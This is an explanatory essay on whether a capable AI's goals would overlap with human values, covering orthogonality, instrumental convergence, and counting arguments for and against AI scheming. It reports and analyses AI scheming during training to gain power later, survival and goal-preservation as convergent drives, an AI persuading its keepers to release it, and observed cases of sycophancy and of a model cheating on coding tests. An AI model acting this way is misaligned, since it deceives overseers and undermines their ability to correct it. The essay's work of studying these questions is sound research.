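# Would a highly capable AI's goals overlap with human goals?

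## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the study of how to make an artificial intelligence pursue the goals people intend it to pursue. Most of the field is about how to succeed, but a related question is what would happen if alignment failed. Suppose an AI became better than people at planning and at acting on its plans, and pursued goals of its own. It might still want some of what humans want, perhaps enough for both to go on living together, or its goals might have nothing in common with human ones. Writers on AI have defended both answers, and much of their disagreement comes from using "overlap" to mean different things.

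### A thousand desires on each side

The question appears in a few lines of an exchange on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long argued about AI risk. The exchange began with "Godshatter Versus Legibility", an essay that a user called LukeOnline posted on 9 April 2022, according to GreaterWrong (2022), a mirror of the forum.

LukeOnline observed that people do not want the maximum of any one thing. Past some point, more economic output, food, political freedom or government control would each cut into something else that people care about. Large organisations, however, push towards whatever they can measure and record. This is the "legibility" of the title. A state that wants to tax a harvest has to know how big it is and who owns it, and the rules that make the harvest easy to measure and tax often make life worse for the farmers. One common fear about AI is that it would pursue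 some similarly narrow target with far more force than any ministry or company. LukeOnline hoped instead that a sufficiently intelligent AI could see why a world that sacrifices everything to one target is a poor world, and might act on that understanding. LukeOnline also speculated that respect for many-sided wants may be as basic to the universe as the number pi.

A commenter answered that an AI's goals can be complicated without resembling ours. Humans with a thousand different desires could build an AI that also has a thousand, and the two might have none in common. The commenter's example was an AI that cares only about paperclips but still faces real dilemmas. It could make its paperclips larger or make more of them. It could make some now, or first build spaceships so that it could make many more on other planets. It might settle on one paperclip the size of Jupiter and a huge number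 of microscopic ones, but humans would be dead whatever it chose.

Elsewhere in the discussion, LukeOnline questioned the assumption that deeply understanding joy and suffering has no correlation at all with caring about them. People who worry about AI often imagine one persuasive enough to talk its keepers into letting it out, which would require it to understand human preferences very well. LukeOnline also asked whether readers wouldn't care about the suffering of conscious creatures found on Io, a moon of Jupiter, even if they had evolved entirely separately from us. Another participant replied that whether humans would care about the aliens is a different question from whether the aliens would care about humans.

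### Godshatter

The word "godshatter" in LukeOnline's title comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky (2007) set out to explain why humans want so many separate things when evolution had, in effect, a single criterion.

That criterion is inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of an organism's genes reach later generations, including the copies its relatives carry. Natural selection favours whatever raises this number and nothing else. A creature that cared about the number directly would eat because it had worked out that starving animals leave no offspring, give up sweets as soon as they did more harm than good, and have no use for contraception. Yudkowsky thinks such a creature is possible in principle.

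Natural selection had no way to build a mind that aimed directly at fitness. The brains available could not foresee that fat eaten in autumn would carry an animal through the winter to mate in spring. So animals evolved rewards for more immediate things that had tended to accompany reproduction: sweet and fatty food, sex, nests, allies, the welfare of siblings. A simple brain could learn that an apple tastes pleasant, but not the long chain of effects that leads from an apple to grandchildren. When human ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had. That was a much smaller change than rebuilding the whole mind around fitness, a concept no one had put into words before the twentieth century.

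Natural selection, which Yudkowsky nicknamed a "blind idiot god", had a single criterion, reproductive success, but it gave humans many different desires. He calls these desires "godshatter", or "a thousand shards of desire". They no longer depend on the process that produced them. People listen to Bach, eat chocolate and have sex with birth control without asking whether any of it will give them more descendants.

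LukeOnline and the commenter could both accept this history, which explains why the list of human goals is so long. How people make an AI determines whether it would also have many goals and whether any of them would match human ones. Training an AI may or may not resemble human evolution.

### Desires, goals and optimisation

In this report, an *agent* is anything that selects actions based on their results, and a *desire* is anything that an agent's choices tend to bring about or protect. In this sense, a chess program whose moves keep shielding its king has a desire to keep the king safe, whether or not it feels anything.

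A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps to get something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives filing a tax return as an example of an instrumental goal, since people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with what they care about. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people eat an apple partly because they like apples, while Yudkowsky's imaginary fitness-seeker would eat it only because doing so helps it have offspring.

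A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that an agent's preferences can be treated as a matter of choosing the highest. Take the commenter's paperclip AI and suppose that it scores an outcome as

$$U = n + 5s,$$

where *n* is the number of paperclips and *s* is the weight in grams of the largest one. It would give up four paperclips to make the largest a gram heavier, because that leaves it one point up, and it would refuse to give up six. When results are uncertain, the usual rule is to multiply the number for each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. An even chance of thirty points or none is then worth fifteen, which beats a certain ten.

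A single utility function can have a thousand terms, so an AI that has one may still have many desires. Human wants do not fit neatly into a utility function, since they are often vague and sometimes contradict one another. The utility function is an idealisation that describes some agents more accurately than others.

*Optimisation* means searching the available options for the one that scores highest. A navigation app optimises when it compares routes between two towns and picks the fastest. A stronger optimiser can search more options and bring about stranger ones, so its exact scoring rule matters more.

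### Two claims about intelligence and goals

Bostrom's paper also contains the statements of two claims that nearly everyone in this debate either relies on or attacks.

He asks the reader to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that these are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. A brilliant AI could care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or about calculating more decimals of pi.

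Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which doesn't include wisdom about which ends to have. To show the difference, he uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. When this man plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit held that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because his argument requires only that the man could still be superb at planning.

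He allows some minor exceptions. A very simple system might not have the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. He also makes plain that the thesis is about which combinations are possible. It does not follow that engineers would find it easy to give a very intelligent agent the goal they had in mind, and the thesis by itself gives no odds on which goals real AIs will end up with. (Critics have challenged it on several grounds, most of them to do with whether intelligence would in fact change what an agent wants.)

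In the *instrumental convergence thesis*, Bostrom claims that some goals are useful as means to a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is the plainest example. An agent with a goal that lies in the future can usually do more for it by still being there, even if it puts no value on its own existence. It also usually has reason to keep its present goals, since a later version of itself that wanted something else would stop working towards them. But an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal, and let others check that it had done so, to make deals that they would otherwise refuse. Resources are also useful for many final goals. The sand-counter and the calculator of pi could both use more computers and electricity.

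So an AI whose final goals are entirely unlike human ones could still seek things that humans seek. This is weak common ground, because two agents that each protect their own survival want different things to survive, and two that need the same field have a reason to conflict. The term *shared desires* therefore covers only final goals that the AI and humans both have.

### Four things that "overlap" can mean

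When LukeOnline and the commenter disagreed about overlap, they were not always disagreeing about the same thing. At least four relations between an AI and human values go by that name:

1. *Understanding.* The AI can recognise a human value and predict what would serve or offend it.
2. *Holding.* The value is also one of the AI's own final goals, which makes it a shared desire.
3. *A shared best outcome.* The outcome that the AI ranks highest, among those it can reach, is also good by human standards.
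4. *Coexistence.* Humans survive beside the AI and keep enough resources and freedom to run their own lives.

No item on this list guarantees the next on its own, though it is easy to assume that it does.

People can understand a value without adopting it. Biologists understand inclusive genetic fitness in detail and can say which behaviour would leave the most descendants, but hardly anyone who learns this makes fitness an aim in life. Yudkowsky imagines the natural response as "Where's the fun in that?" David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century when he argued that a belief cannot move anyone to act without an accompanying desire. Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis can draw support from Hume but does not need him to be right. The fitness example shows that this is possible, but one example cannot settle whether understanding a value and caring about it are correlated,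 which is what LukeOnline had asked.

An AI can hold a desire that humans hold without sharing their best outcome. On an imaginary island of 100 hectares, the people love the forest but also need to eat, and they would be happiest with 60 hectares of trees and 40 of fields. An AI on the island also loves the forest for its own sake and has no other desire. While it can plant only on waste ground, everybody is pleased with it. Once it can decide what happens to the whole island, its best outcome is 100 hectares of trees and no food. The AI really did share the people's love of the forest throughout, and only the amount of land it could reach changed.

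A shared best outcome may not amount to coexistence. Consider an AI that ranks highest a world in which people are healthy, safe, well fed and fond of one another, and in which it makes every important decision because it decides better than they do. That world is good by many human standards, but its inhabitants do not run their own lives, so it is not coexistence in the sense above. Someone who thinks no outcome can be good without self-government would not call this world good, so for them the example does not separate a shared best outcome from coexistence. People disagree about this, so the two ideas should be kept separate.

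Coexistence is also possible without any of the rest. Neighbours who share no aims can still trade, or keep the peace because they would lose too much by fighting. But being harmless doesn't guarantee coexistence. The commenter on LessWrong pointed out that people have built highways over anthills, even though the ants had left them plenty of room and the builders had nothing against the ants.

These gaps give the questions an order. The first is whether the commenter's two lists, a thousand human desires and a thousand AI desires, would be bound to overlap somewhere. If so, much of the worry about whether an AI would hold human values would disappear. If not, it matters where an AI's desires come from, what researchers have found in existing models, and whether more thought would lead an AI from understanding human values to holding them. The remaining questions make sense only after these.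 They are what a powerful optimiser would do with a partial match, and whether an AI that cared only a little about humans, or not at all, could still leave them room to live.

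## Why two large sets of desires can have nothing in common

LukeOnline received the reply that the number of desires an agent has doesn't determine what those desires are. Two agents can each have a thousand desires and share none, just as the even numbers and the odd numbers are both infinite sets with no number in common.

The paperclip AI in that reply already has several conflicting desires. Anyone could extend these to a thousand by adding preferences about wire thickness, finish and the angle of each bend, and none would concern people. LukeOnline had reason to think that an agent with many desires would not sacrifice everything to one of them, but such an agent would only be protecting its other desires.

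Overlap is certain only if the number of possible desires is smaller than the two sets combined. Suppose only 1,500 desires were possible and humans had 1,000 of them. An AI with 1,000 desires could have at most 500 that humans lack, so it would share at least 500 with them. In general, if there are *N* possible desires, humans have *n* of them and the AI has *m*, the two must share at least *n* + *m* − *N*. Once *N* is larger than *n* + *m*, this number is negative and overlap is no longer guaranteed. The paperclip example suggests that *N* is very large, since it is easy to keep inventing desires about wire.

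### What random drawing would give

LukeOnline could weaken the claim from "must overlap" to "would probably overlap". Estimating that probability requires an assumption about how the AI gets its desires. The simplest is that it draws *m* of the *N* possible desires at random, with each equally likely and the human list having no influence on the draw.

Each of the AI's desires then has a probability of *n*/*N* of also being a human one. The AI has *m* desires, so the expected number of shared ones is *nm*/*N*. The probability that a single desire misses the human list is 1 − *n*/*N*, and the probability that all *m* of them miss is roughly that number multiplied by itself *m* times. When *N* is much larger than *n* and *m*, this gives:

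$$E(\text{shared}) = \frac{nm}{N}, \qquad P(\text{none shared}) \approx e^{-nm/N}$$

With a thousand desires on each side, the results are as follows.

| Possible desires (*N*) | Expected number shared | Chance of sharing none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | practically zero |
| 100,000 | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 37% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Having many desires does help LukeOnline's case here, because the expected number of shared desires grows with the product of the two lists' lengths. If there are a million possible desires, the expected number shared is 0.0001 when each side has ten and one when each side has a thousand.

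But sharing something is a long way from sharing much. On average, the AI holds a fraction *m*/*N* of the human list. When *N* is 10,000, some overlap is practically certain, yet the AI still lacks about 900 of the 1,000 human desires. To get half of them by luck, it would need half of all the desires that any agent could have. The hundred that it does share might include a fondness for symmetry and leave out any concern for whether people live. (Even an AI that shared most of the list might prefer a world that is bad for people, which is a separate problem.)

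### How finely to tell desires apart

The answer depends almost entirely on *N*, which can't be found by observation because it depends on how one divides up desires. People like variety in their meals, music and company. The paperclip AI, which settled on one enormous clip and many microscopic ones, might like variety too. The two share a desire if "likes variety" counts as one desire, but not if variety in food and variety in paperclips count separately.

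Changing how the possible desires are listed can raise or lower the calculated chance that two agents share none. Suppose we split each desire in the million-desire case into ten narrower versions, so that *N* rises to ten million. If each agent keeps only one version of each desire it had, both lists stay at 1,000 and the chance of sharing none rises from 37% to 90%. If each agent keeps all ten, both lists grow to 10,000 and the formula puts the chance at 1 in 22,000, even though neither agent has changed. The formula is wrong in the second case because it treats the ten versions as separate draws, when an agent that has one of them has all ten.

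We can sensibly choose the level of detail by asking what would satisfy each desire. Two agents share a desire to the extent that the same outcomes would satisfy both, including outcomes neither has encountered yet. The AI's love of variety fails this test because a galaxy of assorted paperclips would satisfy the AI but not people. Requiring a perfect match would be too strict, though. Two sisters who want their mother to have a good old age may picture it differently, but it would be odd to say they share no desire.

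An argument by Katja Grace of AI Impacts suggests that the strict standard is wrong for AI as well. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace points out that people would probably still differ in their values after any amount of reflection, and that even one person might reach different values depending on how the reflection went. Human values are therefore a region rather than a point, and a future decided by an AI with values inside that region would be no worse, on average, than one decided by some other human. The
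 important question is then how far outside the region an AI's values could lie before the result became bad, and Grace says nobody knows. The set model can't help answer it, because it gives desires that almost match human ones a score of zero, the same as a desire for paperclips.

### Desires with a common source

The assumption that the human list has no influence on the AI's is even more fragile. Suppose that an AI copies 5% of its desires from humans and draws the rest at random. If *c* is the fraction that it copies, the expected number shared becomes:

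$$E(\text{shared}) = cm + (1-c)\frac{nm}{N}$$

If an AI with 1,000 desires copies 5% of them from humans, it shares those 50 whatever *N* is. If there are a billion possible desires, the random draws add, on average, less than a thousandth of a shared desire. The 5% is only an illustration, but it shows that a little copying matters more than any estimate of *N*. Training on human-written text is an obvious way this copying might happen.

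*nm*/*N* would be a poor estimate of how much two people have in common. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but the same evolutionary history produced their brains, which were nearly identical in structure. Bostrom thinks this reasoning extends some way to aliens. It would not be very surprising if an intelligent alien cared about food, temperature, injury or its offspring, and members of a social species might also be loyal to their group and resent those who take without contributing. LukeOnline's imaginary creatures on Io might therefore share some of our motives even though they evolved separately.

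Bostrom says an artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake. But he does not treat its goals as random. Competent designers might give an AI the goals they intended, and a digital copy of a human brain might inherit that person's motives. In either case, the AI's goals would depend on human ones.

Dependence between the two sets could also reduce their overlap. Companies build AI systems to do work, and might train one to close customer complaints quickly, which hardly anyone wants for its own sake. If most of an AI's desires came from tasks like that, it could share fewer of ours than if its desires were drawn at random.

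### The dispute over counting arguments

Someone who sets *N* at a billion and concludes that an AI will not share our desires is making a *counting argument*. People who make such arguments start from the claim that there are far more Xs than Ys, and infer that we should expect X unless there is a reason to expect Y. Most of the debate about counting arguments concerns the narrower question of whether AIs will scheme. A scheming AI behaves well in training because it expects that this will help it, or other AIs, gain power later, and it wants that power to pursue its own goals.

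Joe Carlsmith sets out the counting argument for scheming in *Scheming AIs* (2023). The argument is that a very wide range of goals could lead an AI to scheme, while an AI that scores well in training without scheming needs fairly specific goals. In that sense there are "more" schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith favours a looser version, which holds that there seem to be many ways for an AI to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

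Belrose and Pope (2024) reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They begin by showing that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion.

Belrose and Pope give the example of a neural network that learns to add. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train it by changing the weights in small steps to reduce its errors on a set of examples, usually with a method called stochastic gradient descent. Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 addition problems involving numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. A network could get all 992 right and give any of those answers to each of the other problems, so the number of rules that fit the training examples is 19,999 raised to the power of nearly 100 million. The fraction of these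 rules that also get more than half of the new problems right is so small that the software Belrose and Pope used rounded it to zero.

The network learns to add, although counting the rules would lead us to expect overfitting, where it memorises its examples and fails on everything else. Wider networks usually do better, even though the same reasoning implies they should do worse because they can represent even more of the useless rules.

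Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some of these useless networks by rewarding a network during training for failing on examples outside its training set. The networks were almost perfect on their training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many of them but ended at a network that scored 98.5% on new data, so gradient descent does not pick at random from all the rules that fit the training data.

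Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possible outcomes are equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes, which is the same problem that arose with *N* above. For example, if one divides them into "it happens" and "it doesn't happen", the principle gives every event a 50% chance.

Bertrand's paradox, a geometric puzzle, makes the difficulty precise, and *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a LessWrong essay, applies it to the goals of AIs. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle, is chosen at random. The puzzle is how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

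- If you choose the two end points at random, the probability is 1/3.
- If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the probability is 1/2.
- If you choose a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord, the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats something different as equally likely, and none is correct until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. Similarly, the proportion of possible AI goals that are friendly depends on how one lays out the possibilities. To settle the question, we would need to know how training arrives at one set of goals instead of another.

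In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares these arguments to one that creationists often make. Creationists count the possible sequences of amino acids in a protein, note that hardly any of them work, and conclude that working proteins could not have arisen by chance. Their count may be right, but evolution does not draw sequences at random, because each generation starts from ones that already worked.

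### Counting weights instead of rules

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay that it contains a basic mathematical mistake. The addition example counts rules, but training searches through settings of the weights. Many settings can produce the same behaviour, and a simple behaviour tends to have more settings that produce it than a complicated one does.

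As a toy case, let a program be a string of 100 bits. Suppose a general rule for addition takes up 20 bits and the program ignores the other 80. Then 2⁸⁰ different strings add correctly. Suppose also that a table of memorised answers takes up 60 bits, and the remaining 40 determine what the program does with new problems. Then 2⁴⁰ strings memorise, and they may behave in about a trillion different ways, while the strings with the general rule all behave the same way. But the strings with the general rule outnumber the ones that memorise by about a trillion to one. If we count strings instead of behaviours, most of these programs generalise, and Belrose and Pope's parody no longer works.

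So the parody refutes only counts of behaviours. The corrected count requires knowing how many settings of the weights would produce an AI that cares about people compared with one that does not, and nobody knows this. Researchers have begun to measure related quantities. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the probability that randomly chosen weights would fall in the region around a trained network where its behaviour stays almost the same. The method works on Pythia 31M, a small language model, but it covers only the region around one network, and distant settings might behave in the same way.

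There is also some evidence on whether such counts predict what training produces. According to the *volume hypothesis*, among networks that fit their training examples, those that do well on new data take up much more of the space of weights than those that do badly, and gradient descent finds them mainly for that reason. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that those experiments had used training sets of very different sizes, and tested sizes in between. They estimated how many settings of a network's weights give each combination of accuracy on training data and on new data. Gradient descent's advantage over choosing at random among the settings that fit generally shrank as the amount of training data grew.

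This gives some support to the corrected kind of counting argument, since a count over weights seems to become a better guide as the amount of data grows. But Pakman and colleagues measured accuracy in binary networks, which are far simpler than a modern language model, so using their results to predict what an AI would want is a large extrapolation.

### How much weight a count deserves

Carlsmith replied, in the same discussion, that we still have to make some estimate when we are ignorant. Suppose all we know about Bob is that he ate at a restaurant on Saturday, in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. Now suppose we learn that he played golf the week before, although the town has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting would have misled us about the golf, but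 it is not clear that this should change our guess about the restaurant. In Carlsmith's analogy, overfitting corresponds to the golf. Somebody who knew nothing about neural networks might reasonably have expected them to overfit, and finding out that they don't would not have taught that person much about scheming.

He also asks how Belrose and Pope would handle a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer. No one designed the town to work like a fair die, yet most people would spread their suspicion widely before they had any evidence. But he readily accepts that knowing Bob's tastes would matter more than the number of restaurants, and that knowing what training favours would matter more than the number of goals.

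His reply is a persuasive argument that counts are worth something, but a much weaker reason to trust any particular count. Desires, unlike restaurants, don't come in units that everyone recognises, as the two ways of counting variety showed. Matthew Barnett, another participant, found the counting arguments weak but objected to the claim that they provide "no evidence". He also thought it was too early to be as confident as Belrose and Pope, who concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. He considered it more plausible that training might reward scheming by mistake.

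Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay later raised some evidence about goals in particular. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The program learned to go right, whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in just a couple of percent of the training games, the program learned to go for the coin. A huge number of bizarre goals would have fitted those altered games equally well, so anyone who only counted the possible goals would have predicted failure again.

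Another commenter answered that the coin program is a poor model for an AI that knows it is in training. Whatever such an AI wanted, it might do best by behaving well until it was free to act. More examples of good behaviour would then not distinguish AIs that share our desires from those that don't. If that is right, training could make an AI's behaviour look human while copying very few of our desires into its final goals, and *c* in the formula above could be close to zero.

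Belrose and Pope dispute the picture of goals behind this answer. They think an AI's goal is a convenient description of how it behaves, not something stored inside it. They compare this to an old puzzle about frogs. In a pond where the small black dots are all flies, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots snap at the same things, and Belrose and Pope see no deeper fact about which one the frog is after. Training shapes behaviour, they argue, and there is no separate step in which an AI could get a strange goal at random. Carlsmith objects that people do act on goals that they represent to themselves. For example, he buys a flight to New York because he wants to be there. A capable planner might work the same way, and then it would matter a great deal whether it aimed at flies or dots once it left the pond and met black dots that weren't flies.

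A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* defended the pessimistic count by arguing that, although there may be many ways to lay out the space of possible minds, friendly goals are rare in almost all of them unless one builds in very specific information. The essay's author replied with an example from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, yet it is not hard for selection to produce legs. The author still accepts a count as some evidence, but thinks it should get less weight the further it is from how people actually train AI systems.

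Training builds specific information into an AI, and much of that information is about people. Still, the commenter who gave the paperclip AI example needed to show only that a mind could have many desires and none of ours, and no result about training or probability can refute that. Whether such a mind is likely depends on how an AI acquires its desires, not on how many desires humans and the AI each have.

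## Where an AI's desires come from

If a little copying from humans matters more than the length of either list of desires, we next need to find out where copying could happen. Humans got their desires from natural selection, upbringing and culture, while a present-day AI gets its desires from training. Developers train it in stages, and human desires enter each stage in a different way.

### How people came to like sugar

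A taste for sugar is one of the shards in Yudkowsky's account of godshatter. Sweetness was a good sign that a fruit contained energy, so ancestors who enjoyed it tended to leave more offspring. According to the anthropology magazine Sapiens, natural selection turns a response into an instinct when the response remains advantageous across generations. Newborns reject bitter tastes, which can mean poison, without learning to, and experiments repeatedly find that they accept sugar.

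Babies inherit a liking for sweetness, but not the reason it evolved. Sweetness was a *proxy* for energy, meaning a stand-in that usually matches the real target but can differ from it in unusual cases. The artificial sweetener sucralose, for example, tastes sweet but gives the body practically no energy, and many people buy it for that reason. Liking sweetness and seeking energy were always different desires, although for millions of years they led to eating the same foods.

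A child then builds on what she inherits by learning which foods are sweet and what her neighbours admire. She comes to want particular things that her genes could not specify.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, emphasize this history in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that a superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. In *A lot of people want kids*, a page of the book's online supplement, they answer the objection that humans still want children. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery and makes the child immune to every illness. They expect that most parents would come to welcome it, even though the child would no longer carry their genes. Such parents want healthy children, and until now they could only have children by passing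 on their DNA.

### What each stage of training could copy

Pretraining is the most obvious stage at which an AI could copy human desires. Engineers start with random weights and have the network predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of mostly human text. They keep adjusting the weights to make the actual next word more probable. To predict how a letter of apology continues, it helps to know what people apologise for and what they hope to gain, so a network that predicts well ends up knowing a lot about human wants. It can also write as though it had those wants. Given the start of a diary, it can continue as a person trying to save a marriage, and that person may be gentle or vicious because the internet contains both.

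*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, also from the supplement, compares such a model to an actress who has studied all the drunks in a bar. She could learn to predict each drunk without drinking, and being drunk would make her worse at it, since she might confuse one drunk with another. People often predict what an angry friend will do by letting themselves feel a little of the anger, which works because both have the same kind of brain. A language model doesn't begin with a human-like brain, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to predict anger in some other way. They think developers could get beautiful sentiments out of a model by training it only on humanity's kind remarks, but that the result "wouldn't be real."

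The comparison with an actress is a good reason to doubt that a model feels what it predicts, but a weaker reason to doubt that it has human desires, since a desire need not involve any feeling. A model that acted as an honest person would in every situation, including new ones with a great deal at stake, would have a desire for honesty, however it worked inside. The comparison is worrying because an actress has a life of her own outside her roles. Predicting text would not obviously give a model any aims outside the characters it plays, except perhaps a preference for text that is easy to predict, though later training might give it some.

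After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on human ratings. People choose the better of two answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score highly with the second. Some companies have an AI do part of the rating. Raters tend to prefer honest, patient and useful answers, so this stage can select a decent character from the many in the pretraining text and make it appear nearly every time.

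But a rating is a proxy too. Raters like praise and agreement, and they can't reward a true answer that they mistake for a false one. Fine-tuning favours answers that please raters over answers that help them when the two differ. ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after one update. Yudkowsky and Soares include this in a list of worrying cases, which is quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

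Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks. The model tries to solve a problem, often in mathematics or programming, and a computer program checks the result. The developers then adjust the model's weights to make whatever it did in successful attempts more likely. People choose the tasks and write the checking programs, but the model no longer has to imitate anything a person wrote.

This leaves more room for desires that people don't have. An AI might come to value exploring for its own sake because exploring had helped it solve problems. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that such a drive could look like human curiosity and still lead a superintelligence to do things that nobody would want. An AI might also come to want to pass the check by any available means. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, according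 to the list that Barnett and his co-authors quote. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* treats some form of reward-seeking as quite plausible, such as an AI wanting a grader to give it a high score. Many students also want high marks more than they want to learn, but usually because of what the marks lead to.

### The aliens who counted stones

A chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opens with a parable about intelligent aliens who believe a nest should contain a prime number of stones. They take this as seriously as humans take their own ideals, though it seems arbitrary to everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares say that most other species would not fill their homes with prime numbers of stones, because "there are a lot of other directions one could steer". They think that, for the same reason, most powerful AIs built by anything like current methods would not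 choose a future full of happy, free people.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion *IABIED misc discussion thread* recognised this as a counting argument and thought it needed further reasons to show that developers will miss their target.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main further reason is a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness and produced people who want sex, fame and ice cream. Training that favours helpfulness might similarly produce an AI that wants things that happened to go with being helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that cared about friendliness only in the way humans care about fitness would eventually invent a way to satisfy its desire without doing people any good, much as humans invented birth control and can have sex without reproducing.

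How far the comparison holds depends on whether human kindness was an unlikely accident and whether training resembles natural selection closely enough.

### Whether kindness was an accident

One hope is that kindness is a common result of growing up among other agents. If others reward a young mind for cooperating and punish it for cheating, its easiest way to do well might be to start caring about them. This seems to have happened to humans. Sociopaths remain a minority, partly because people are fairly good at spotting partners who don't care about them.

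Yudkowsky and Soares think that this overstates how typical humans are. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they sketch one way empathy could have begun. Our ancestors needed to know which members of the group were about to betray them, and the most convenient model of another brain was their own. But imagining someone else's experience was never fully separate from having one, so people wince when a rock lands on somebody else's toe. Nothing in an AI resembles a human brain at the start of training, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself.

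Other parts of the story also look accidental to Yudkowsky and Soares. Friendship grew out of a need for allies, and in humans it blurred with family feeling into a more general goodwill. Aliens who were better at arithmetic before they began to live in large groups might have evolved feelings that tracked relatedness exactly, with more loyalty to a relative who shares 50% of their genes than to one who shares 12.5%, and might never have felt anything for strangers. Culture added more accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares think the campaign against slavery owed a lot to the Christian belief that God made all human beings, and they are unsure whether people would have come to value everyone equally without it.

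Soares has also argued that there are many ways to get the benefits of kindness without being kind. An agent could build a reputation for honesty, let others inspect its reasoning, or merge completely with its allies. Even an agent that adopted some of its partners' aims could do so in ways people would hardly recognise, because it could differ from humans in how much of another's aims it adopts, how long it stays patient, and what it counts as cheating. Power corrupts humans, and an AI might be corrupted by some other kind of power that nobody would know to guard against.

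Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objects that listing the causes of human kindness doesn't show that kindness is rare. If several separate features of human history each made people kinder, other species would presumably have had different features that made them kinder too. Christiano thinks humans are fair evidence, though only one case, because nobody picked them for being unusually kind. Any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will be kind. By contrast, someone who expects aliens to enjoy art because humans do may be generalising from a human oddity.

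The disagreement depends partly on how the causes combine. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten causes and that a mind has a 50% chance of having each one. If each cause produces some kindness on its own, only one mind in 1,024 has no kindness, and 89% have between three and seven of the causes. If kindness requires all ten causes, only one mind in 1,024 has any kindness.

Christiano reads the list in the first way, and for some basic regard for others this seems right. Attachment to children and the habit of returning favours look like separate routes to it, and neither needs the other. Soares's point about details fits the second reading, since missing any one of them might produce something that people wouldn't call kindness. So some regard for others could be common among minds even if the human version is rare. (How much the common kind would be worth to humans is a separate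 question.)

Other animals provide some evidence too, but not much. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page by Yudkowsky and Soares, notes that lions routinely kill other lions' cubs to have more of their own. But no lion can think about what a stranger would want, and humans are still the only animals known to have done this on a large scale.

Christiano thinks that AI training also encourages kindness. Models learn to imitate humans, who are known to be kind, and being kind to people is a good strategy during training. He could accept a probability of 50%, or somewhat less, that an AI would care about people at least a tiny amount, but not one close to zero.

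### Genes and weights

The human genome has about three billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes of information, with which to build an entire brain, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network directly. Both sides of the debate think this difference is important, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the small size of the human genome helped to make humans honest. Our ancestors had to seem trustworthy long before they were clever enough to tell when a lie was safe, and their genes had no room for a complete set of instructions for lying. It was simpler for evolution to make people who actually cared about honesty. A large network has room for a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so gradient descent could make a model sound honest without making it care about honesty.

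Barnett and colleagues argue that natural selection had so little control over what people want because the genome is small. Genes contain nothing that a person learns during life, so selection could shape particular motives only crudely. Gradient descent changes the network that produces the behaviour, and in this respect it is more like learning in a brain than like evolution. They conclude that "You do get what you train for," and give the example of a child who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral. The child will very probably come to think so too.

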